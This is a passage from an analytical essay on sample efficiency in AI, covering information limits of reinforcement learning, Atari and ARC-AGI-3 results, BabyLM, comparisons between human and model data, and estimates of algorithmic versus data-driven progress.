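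The strongest reply is that reinforcement learning gets fewer bits, but more valuable ones. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is hardly possible in pretraining. It argues that this is because every bit from a check concerns success at the task, while most of the bits in text concern other things, such as which of two synonyms a writer happened to choose. It also reports that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts, token by token, supplies far more bits but works less well. If so, the number of bits can't be what matters most, but the essay gives no figures for that comparison and calls its own explanation speculative. Dwarkesh makes a milder version of the same reply, that the bits are fewer but very valuable.

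According to both essays, a model needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning can begin. A pretrained model may need only a small adjustment, which takes few bits, while learning a language from nothing takes a great many. Reinforcement learning can therefore look very efficient on language models and very inefficient on game-playing programs that start from scratch. Like the model that learned Python after English, the language model looks efficient only if its pretraining isn't counted.

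Another reply is that H(p) limits only the information in the final verdict. A rollout may contain much more, such as the error message from a program that crashed. Dwarkesh's example is an entrepreneur, who learns very little from the fact that a company failed and a great deal from running it. Training methods can use some of this extra information. AlphaZero searches ahead before each move and trains its network to predict the result of the search, so it gets a training signal at every move as well as at the end of the game. Partial credit also raises the limit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

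### Learning more from an observation and choosing better ones

"Sample efficiency" has a second ambiguity when the learner influences what it observes. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in AI and science, divides the production of research into three factors. Throughput is the number of experiments or observations, modelling efficiency is how much general insight the learner gets from each one, and exploration quality is how informative the chosen experiments are. Sourbut notes that people use "sample efficiency" for both modelling efficiency and exploration quality.

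Suppose a safety switch trips above some unknown temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within 0.1 degrees. Testing at random temperatures typically takes about 2,000 tests to narrow the range that far, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only 10. The engineer draws the right conclusion from every test either way, so modelling efficiency is the same and the 200-fold difference comes from exploration. A test in the middle has an even chance of tripping the switch, so it yields one full bit, and ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

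In the product rule, throughput is n, and the other two factors, which need not improve together, both go into e. When language models are trained, developers do much of the work of choosing problems. Khatri and colleagues dropped problems from later passes once the model solved them at least 90 per cent of the time, and the model ended up with a higher success rate. Exploration quality improved, but because of a rule that people wrote. An e measured on problems that someone else selected is weak evidence of how well a system would choose its own experiments, which matters for forecasts about automated research.

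### Two hours of Atari

The best long record of sample efficiency in reinforcement learning comes from games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. In 2015 DeepMind's program DQN learned to play many of them from pixels, training separately on each game for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play. By 2020 the largest projects used 90 billion frames per game, or nearly 48 years of play.

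Since samples had grown 450-fold, better scores did not necessarily mean that programs learned more from each sample. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) therefore held the score fixed and used published learning curves to find how many frames each new program needed to reach it. Efficiency doubled every 11 months for DQN's score and every 10, 15 and 18 months for the scores of three later programs, so the rate of progress depended on the target score.

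Dorner also compared the record scores with and without a limit of 200 million frames. The unlimited record doubled about every 12 months and the limited one about every 23. Dorner takes this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from more samples and half from better algorithms and more compute, though the trend lines rest on few data points. Progress was also uneven, with hardly any in 2016. Two of the largest gains of 2019 at small sample sizes came essentially from retuning Rainbow, a program from 2017, so some of the measured growth in e could have been achieved two years earlier.

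By then researchers had begun to compete on Atari 100K, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. That is just under two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the professional tester who set the human scores had. EfficientZero reached human level on average in 2021. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) did the same with BBF, a simpler program that needed much less compute. BBF roughly matched DQN with 500 times less data. A 500-fold gain between early 2015 and May 2023 is one doubling every 11 months, the pace Dorner had found, although the two comparisons average the games differently.

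Much of this efficiency came from using more compute per action. DQN updates its network once every four actions, while BBF does so eight times per action. BBF therefore took 500 times fewer actions than DQN but made only about 16 times fewer updates, and each one adjusted a much larger network. To stop the network from overfitting, BBF partly resets it at regular intervals. It also learns to predict features of upcoming frames, so it can learn even when the score does not change. EfficientZero does something very similar. BBF performed much worse without this prediction task, as would be expected from the information argument, because game scores alone convey very little.

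The Atari results also include an efficiency gain that faded with more data. SR-SPR, the program on which Schwarzer and colleagues built BBF, clearly outperformed its predecessor at 100,000 actions, but by a million actions the lead had almost disappeared. BBF stayed ahead of both.

The usual measure of "human level" averages the middle half of the scores, so it ignores the worst failures. In a comparison in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), BBF beat the human score in only 12 of the 26 games. The 26 also leave out games that require advanced exploration, so the benchmark mostly measures modelling efficiency. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a program that beat the human score in all 57 standard games. It needed 390 million frames, about 1,800 hours of play, while an earlier program had needed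 78 billion frames. This 200-fold reduction in frames is for beating the human score in all 57 games, and the average reduction per game was 63-fold. *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, where exploration is especially hard, were among the last games in which the human score was beaten.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended EfficientZero to simulated robots and other continuous control tasks, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes it as the best program on Atari 100K at the time. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five BBF networks and raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is human level, using about 8 times the compute. A single network of about the same total size used 14 times the compute of BBF and scored only 0.72. They made two updates per action to save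 compute, which lowered all their scores. Kim and colleagues had similarly found that, for language models, extra compute saved more data when it went into several models than into one large one.

### Scaling curves for language models

Reinforcement learning became a major part of training language models only recently, and in early 2025 it was still cheap compared with pretraining. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero took 100,000 hours of graphics-processor time, 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. They spent four times as long on finding out how the gains grow with compute. Their formula is

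R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the success rate on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value and C is the compute used in reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis. With B = 2, close to the value for their final recipe, three times C_mid gives 90 per cent of the possible gain and ten times gives 99 per cent.

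For a fixed model and a fixed rollout length, compute is roughly proportional to the number of rollouts, so the formula can be used to test the product rule. If a new method only divides C_mid by k, it does as well as the old method with k times the compute at every point on the curve, so the rule holds exactly. But the methods Khatri and colleagues compared often had different ceilings, which break the rule just as different floors do for loss. In one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Curves also crossed, because larger batches and longer rollouts slowed early gains but led to higher ceilings.

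Khatri and colleagues extrapolated the curve from the first 50,000 processor-hours of their largest run to 100,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. The ceiling is specific to the model, recipe and set of problems, so it is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size grows as a power law of training compute, so the gains should last longer if developers enlarge the model as they add compute.

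Some runs do not level off within the range that researchers can test. Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, then followed the runs to step 350. Both formulas fitted the early steps almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference may be due to chance. In their theory, both formulas approximate the same process over a limited range, and the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight anyway.

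*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also notes that the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is small near the start, largest in the middle and small again near the ceiling. Two forecasters could therefore get quite different estimates of the returns to reinforcement learning from the same model if one measured them on easy problems and the other on hard ones.

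### Whether the gains spread

Ord suggested in 2025 that reinforcement learning would make models very good at the trained tasks but bring fewer unexpected gains on other tasks, because it supplies so little information. Pretraining text, unlike a set of mathematics problems, covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every task. Which tasks improve depends on the original model as well as the data. When performance on a task falls, no positive value of e describes the effect of the extra rollouts.

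Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. In most of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, especially in mathematics, the trained model solved more problems than the original on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On the planning puzzle BoxNet, however, training a Qwen model on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024.

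Greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability when a task has many steps. One example in the LessWrong discussion *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity* is a task with 20 steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, so it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the task 36 per cent of the time. One participant replied that if this is all reinforcement learning does, the gains will end once every step is reliable.

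To see whether it does more, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 solutions per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16. Sixteen solutions are too few to establish that these strategies were new, because a strategy that the original model used 5 per cent of the time would have a 44 per cent chance of not appearing among them.

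## Comparing how much data people and models need

Arguments about how efficiently machines learn usually compare them with people. Comparing a lifetime's experience with a training set, Dwarkesh estimates that models need thousands to millions of times more data than people do. The estimate depends on what counts as experience and on whether the person and the model end up equally capable.

### Words heard and miles driven

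Dwarkesh assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes 197 million words, close to his figure of 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses a higher estimate, about 350 million words by college age. English words average about 1.3 tokens, so the two estimates come to 260 million and 455 million tokens.

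| Words by adulthood | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | 100 trillion | 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 38,000 times as much | 380,000 times | 1.2 million times |
| 350 million | 22,000 times as much | 220,000 times | 660,000 times |

Dwarkesh puts the gap at a factor of nearly a million, which assumes the lower estimate for people and a very large training set. A factor of 100,000 is closer to the middle of the range.

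But sample efficiency compares amounts of data at equal performance, and an 18-year-old and a large model are good at different things. The model has learned far more facts than any person. If it has learned 1,000 times as many from 100,000 times as much text, it has needed 100 times as much text per fact. That ratio still overstates the gap in efficiency, because the remaining facts get rarer as a learner learns more. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, with α = 0.4, even a learner as efficient as a person would learn only about 3,700 times as many skills from 100,000 times as many samples.

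The driving comparison also depends on what is counted. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, about 330,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software, about 17 million times as far as the teenager. Dwarkesh's more careful comparison counts the teenager's 16 years of life as training too, and still finds a gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times.

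Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. Driving Tesla's 10 billion miles at 30 miles an hour would take 3,800 times as long, which is within his range, but driving Waymo's 200 million would take only 76 times as long. Neither mileage is the size of a training set, because Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles and a company does not need to train on every uneventful mile its cars record.

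### Evolution as earlier training

Dwarkesh answers the common objection that evolution has already done the pretraining for people by arguing that the human genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it is 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters has four possible values and so carries only 2 bits. A model with 5 trillion parameters stored in 16 bits each takes up 10,000 gigabytes, about 13,000 times as much. Evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network in the genome, and the corrected figure strengthens his argument.

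It could still save a lot of data. In the PAC bound from the first section, each bit of advance knowledge halves the list of possible rules and saves about 14 examples at 5 per cent error. A million bits, a tiny part of the genome, would lower the bound by about 14 million examples. Dwarkesh similarly guesses that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the brain does the equivalent of parameter training during life.

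His second reply, which doesn't depend on the genome, is that even if evolution accounts for pretraining, it doesn't explain why models need so much data afterwards. An educated person can learn a new programming language without being taught by 100 professors, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill.

People learn so quickly partly because of what they already know, whether inherited or learned in childhood. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game with ladders, spikes and a key to hide what the objects were. Players finished the original in under two minutes but took over 20 when the main visual cues about objects were hidden. A learning program with no prior knowledge of objects, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, did about as well when they were disguised. The Atari comparisons in the previous section,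 which gave people and untrained programs the same two hours, therefore measured prior knowledge as well as learning.

### What the senses add

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Dwarkesh estimates that all the senses together would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still well short of a large training set. But Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig cells, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. That adds up to 2 × 10^15 bits over 200 million waking seconds, roughly the first 12 years of life. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token of text, this equals about 670 trillion tokens, more than the largest models are trained on, so by this measure people are no longer more data-efficient than models.

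The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands, largely because the eye's signal is so repetitive. A wall looks much the same from one second to the next, and nobody has a standard for how much of the repetition to remove before counting, so the sample count n is barely defined for a lifetime of seeing.

Dwarkesh's better argument doesn't depend on counting tokens. People who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of tokens they miss can't be what makes people intelligent. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, makes the same point. He estimates that over 99 per cent of sensory data is visual, so if the amount of data were what mattered, people born blind would be at an enormous disadvantage.

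This is good evidence that the quantity of sensation isn't the explanation. It leaves open whether everyone needs some experience of a world they can touch and act on, since blind and deaf children have plenty of that. Acting also lets a child choose what to learn from, by dropping a cup again or asking what a word means. The previous section called this exploration quality, and a fixed body of text offers none of it.

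### Is a prompt the fairer comparison?

The opposing view attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons. A teenager's 20 hours of driving practice resemble fine-tuning after 16 years of pretraining, so the fair comparison is with a trained model learning something new. Current models can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a programming tool after reading its manual once. If only the prompt counts as data, a model learning in context can be about as sample-efficient as a person.

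On this view, the rest of the gap has ordinary causes. Brains are larger than current models, at least if a synapse counts as a parameter. Developers had plenty of cheap text and little reason to use less of it. They have also hardly begun to use some of the methods that save data, such as having a model learn a simulation of the world and practise inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a program called Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of recorded play from the game Minecraft. It learned to simulate the game, practised in that simulation, and then collected diamonds in the real game, which it had never played. It did much better than earlier methods that used 100 times as much data. Most methods that save data use extra computation, as the ensembles and rewritten text in earlier sections did, so on this view people's efficiency is not evidence that AI researchers have missed an algorithm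 that needs little computation.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with everything Waymo has done, but points out that the fair version of the experiment would fail. Nobody can give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, add 30 hours of driving, and get a competent driver. If this worked, it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

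People usually answer that such a model would be too big for a car. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which is a tiny fraction of the number of synapses in the brain. Byrnes doubts that size or cost is the obstacle. The memory limit applies only to the finished model driving a car, and a laboratory could run the experiment in a data centre. Until someone does, a missing algorithm and a shortage of computation both remain possible explanations.

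Byrnes also objects to counting practice inside a simulation, or repeated passes over the same text, as human-like efficiency. Suppose a successor to AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules, then played tens of millions more in its own simulation. Byrnes would still take the simulated games into account, because a person who replays a chess game mentally is using time that could have gone into a new one. A developer who is short of data can ignore this objection, since practice that requires only computation is what such a developer wants. But it matters when comparing models with people, whose mental practice has to fit into the same few decades as their real experience.

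### Models on a child's supply of words

BabyLM, a yearly research competition that began in 2023, tests part of this comparison directly by training models on roughly as many words as a child hears. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. For 2026, the organizers added a track that covers English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

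Language models need relatively little text to learn grammar. The main test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family, whose training sets run to trillions of tokens.

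In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the strongest models from several years and found that they did not consistently reach human level across different tests of syntax. The best scores were 81 per cent for models trained on 10 million words and 86 per cent for those trained on 100 million.

Outside grammar, the results are much worse. Scores on a 2025 test of basic world knowledge stayed close to chance. The models also fell short of people on a set of reading and reasoning tasks, even after being fine-tuned on them. Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were far behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

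The 2026 entries have the same weaknesses. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track on 8 September:

| Test | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 67 to 73 (guessing gives 50) |
| Judging everyday physical actions | 36 to 41 (guessing gives 37.5) |
| Tracking objects as they move | 17 to 29 |

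The ranking uses the average of nine measures, so the leaders may not be the best at grammar. The first-place models came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that did the research itself, from reading the literature to running the experiments. Their average of 42.25 was only 0.45 points above the best entry from anyone else.

Progress in the 100-million-word track has been slow too. In 2025 the organizers retrained the previous year's winning design as a baseline, and its best version scored 63.0 on the language tasks, while the 2025 winner scored 58.4. The same design scored 57.3 with 10 million words, so ten times the data raised the score more than a year of new ideas did, although the 10-million-word version was also a smaller model.

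The organizers had hoped to test models by putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them, but models trained on so little text could not learn reliably that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the internal mechanism for in-context learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 10 to 19 times as much language as a person meets by adulthood, if that amount is estimated at 200 million words. So a model needs far more language than a person hears growing up to develop the quick learning from prompts that makes the comparison with people look fair.

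BabyLM is still only a rough imitation of childhood. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes over the text, so a model may see a billion words. The organizers had earlier defended repetition by arguing that people can go back to their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that this is a large and unjustified assumption about how children learn grammar. The text also isn't much like what children hear. Speech addressed to children made up only about 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's training data. But more child-like text has had mixed effects on scores, and arranging it by hand from simple to difficult hasn't consistently improved them, so children's advantage probably doesn't come from the choice of words they hear.

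### Learning an unfamiliar game

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the learner already knows and has experienced. Under this definition, the central issue is how fast a model can learn after its training. Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor measure because a developer can produce it with enough data or built-in knowledge. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, describes efficiency in learning as the rate at which a player turns information from an environment into a working strategy.

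The latest of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. Chollet (2026) describes it as a set of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation kept only games that at least two people had solved independently. About 500 members of the public took part, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished. Leaving out those who gave up makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat.

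The score is based on the square of a model's efficiency relative to that baseline, according to The Decoder, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The 100 per cent often quoted for people is on a different scale, because it means only that people have solved every game.

In March every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models sometimes finished a level without having learned the game, and so could not apply what had worked to the next one. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 52 per cent fewer per level on average. It wrote compact, almost algebraic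 notes on each game's rules and used them to plan its moves. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines.

These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores from the foundation's annual results of 4 December, which the table shows alongside those from September.

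| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.7 per cent for it, without naming the harness used for that score.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, which is still a very large gain. Memory was a big part of the difference between harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning between moves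 and condensing the history tripled Sol's score. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none. Sample efficiency on a new task therefore depends on the whole system, including its memory, and can rise sharply without further training of the model.

The number of actions measures only part of what Chollet's definition covers. It leaves out the trillions of tokens the model was trained on, any practice on similar games during training, and the computation between moves. The games are also small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Still, the result shows that a trained model can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a typical person needs, which is evidence against the idea that current models learn everything slowly.

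The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Sample efficiency may be the wrong measure for that. Byrnes complains that the term has no clear meaning for things nobody has done before, because there are no earlier examples. For instance, Levent Alpöge and Claude had no earlier proof to learn from when they proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The comparison still makes sense wherever some learning takes place, such as in a newcomer's first weeks in a job, but this limits the measure to one part of what people and models can do.

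### Equal products, unequal learners

If we take the word counts at face value, a model has 100,000 times as much data as a person and one hundred-thousandth of the efficiency, so n × e is the same for both and the product rule predicts equal capability.

The prediction is right in a simple case. Suppose a person needs 10 examples to learn a skill and a model needs a million. The person has time for 20,000 examples in a lifetime, and the model trains on 2 billion. If the examples are divided evenly among skills, the person and the model can each learn 2,000 skills.

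If a hospital introduces a new procedure and has only 50 recorded cases of it, a person who needs 10 examples to learn it has enough, but a model that needs 1 million has far too few. The model's 2 billion examples of other things help only if they taught it something that carries over to the new procedure. Without that transfer, the model can't learn skills for which few examples exist, even when a person can.

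The model has advantages that the product also leaves out. A person's n stops growing when they die, but a developer can keep adding data and compute. The developer also has to train the model only once, because every copy has all 2,000 skills. As Dwarkesh notes, nobody would train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a company can train a model this way and spread the cost over billions of uses.

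The measured results deviate from the rule more than this example does. Using e = 1/100,000 from the word counts, a forecaster would expect Astra to need 100,000 times as many actions as a person in a new game, but it needed about half as many. Using e = 2 from the games, the forecaster would expect a model to learn as much from 100 million words as a child does from 200 million, but the BabyLM models can barely keep track of which object is in which box.

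## How much past progress came from data and how much from better algorithms

Applying the product rule to the history of AI requires separate records of how n and e have grown. The figures usually quoted for "algorithmic progress" provide neither, because they measure compute efficiency and most of them count better training data as a better algorithm. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency, measured in compute, improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year.

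A gain in compute efficiency can leave sample efficiency unchanged. If a new design uses only half of a model's parameters for each token and learns equally well, it halves the compute but needs just as many tokens. Other improvements save both compute and data, but by different factors. If a developer scales model size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, a fourfold saving in compute means half the parameters and half the tokens.

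The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The statistical model behind this figure contains the product rule. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, writes it as

L = E + A/(N × q_N)^α + B/(D × q_D)^β,

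where q_N and q_D stand for how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its data, and both grow exponentially with the calendar year. D × q_D is n × e. Because D only counts tokens, q_D also includes any improvement in the quality of the text.

The historical data constrain q_D only weakly. Anson Ho, who led that work, reviewed the field for the research organization Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho reports that the fit attributed most of the progress to data efficiency, but that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to parameter efficiency. The estimate for total compute efficiency was more stable.

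Whitfill also objects that the model assumes every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Some have better methods, which may affect how much data they choose to use. If those laboratories use less data, the fit will underestimate the value of data and attribute gains from larger datasets to the passage of time. Experiments that hold the method fixed give β ≈ 0.37, while the historical fit gave about 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, Whitfill's first guess is that the rate is about nine times too high. At a ninth of the rate, a threefold annual gain becomes a gain of 13 per cent. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and that the bias could instead make the estimated rate too low.

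### Old and new recipes, old and new data

Experiments avoid this problem, because the researcher decides which methods go with which data. Dwarkesh ran one with Jerry Han, a college student. He described the plan in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 episode of his podcast, and they published the results in September. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe (the design, optimizer and training settings) and one public dataset. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo-2's. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select pages from scrapes of the whole web.

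They trained models with different combinations of recipe and data at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, and looked for the best split between model size and training tokens in each case. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing them by loss would have favored models whose training data resembled the test text. From these scores they calculated how much less compute the newer recipe or data needed to match the older one.

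| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Newer data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Both together | 1.57× | About 15× |

The two gains multiply to 44, but changing both brought a gain of only about 15, so multiplying the separate gains overestimates the total by a factor of about three.

This is surprising, because Dwarkesh and Han also report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They trained models with all 49 combinations of recipe and data at about 3 × 10^18 operations. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the data explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores. Suppose a new recipe adds 2 points, new data add 4, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 4. The recipe is then equivalent to 3.2 times the compute, and the data to 10 times. Together they add 6 points, which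 is equivalent to 32 times the compute, the product of the two separate multipliers.

But this works only if the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for every combination. A grid at a single budget can't establish that. If the slopes differ or the lines bend, scores can add up at one budget even though the compute gains don't multiply. The other 12 per cent of the variance may also matter. It contains random noise, since each combination had only one run, and any real interaction between recipe and data.

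Neither 12.0 nor 3.7 measures a change in n, which matters more for the product rule. At 10^19 operations and 20 tokens per parameter, a model trains on about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply without repetition. Newer data helped because the model learned more of what the tests measured from each token, so both gains belong in e. The experiment divides e into a part due to text and a part due to method, but it doesn't measure how much developers gained from having more text.

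The result for data also depends on the tests. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, although it is later and larger. It draws on 22 sources, including scientific papers, program code, legal opinions and patents, and little of that helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Its wider coverage might have helped on other tests. Dwarkesh and Han expect that programming tests, for example, would have given very different figures.

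They are also cautious about scale. Their largest compute budget is about 300 million times smaller than what Dwarkesh's rough figures imply for the largest current models. They suspect that better filtering matters less for large models. They also think newer recipes mainly helped by making large training runs possible. Many changes since 2019 keep long runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, so they bring little or no measured gain on a small run that would have finished anyway.

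There is some evidence that the choice of data still matters in bigger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Nvidia in which models with 8 billion parameters were each trained on a trillion tokens, nearly 5,000 times Dwarkesh and Han's largest budget. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 with the best data collection, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. This 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the paper's new architecture. But all three are modern, filtered collections, so we can't use the comparison to work out how much of the 12-fold gain since 2019 would remain at that scale.

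### Gains that grow with compute

Small experiments could also understate what better algorithms contribute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute. Its aim was to explain the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The team changed one component of a small model at a time, such as the optimizer or how the model encodes word order. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but a model with all the changes was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM baseline. As with Dwarkesh and Han's recipes and data, the combined gain was about a third of the product.

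Small improvements therefore could not explain a factor of 22,000, so the team measured how the gains change with scale. In their fits, reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. With those exponents, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 1.9. When the team extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, all the changes they considered together gave a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and data.

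So a large part of what looked like steady invention after 2017 may have been one invention becoming more valuable as budgets grew. The measured rate of progress then depends on the reference method. The paper gives a hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

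But the total of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Making the gap between the two exponents up to 25 per cent smaller or larger gives totals from 485 to about 36,000. The team ran no experiments on data. They excluded a published estimate that better datasets gave at most a threefold gain because they considered it too uncertain, and they acknowledge that newer datasets could have a larger effect.

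Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that scale may matter even more than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats mixture-of-experts designs as giving a constant twofold gain, but one other study estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute. Forethought also cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew. If gains from recipes grow with scale and gains from filtering shrink, Dwarkesh and Han's ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 exaggerates the contribution of data to the largest models. Their experiment is good evidence about small models, but I would not put a number on the split for large ones.

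### Why the annual rates differ so much

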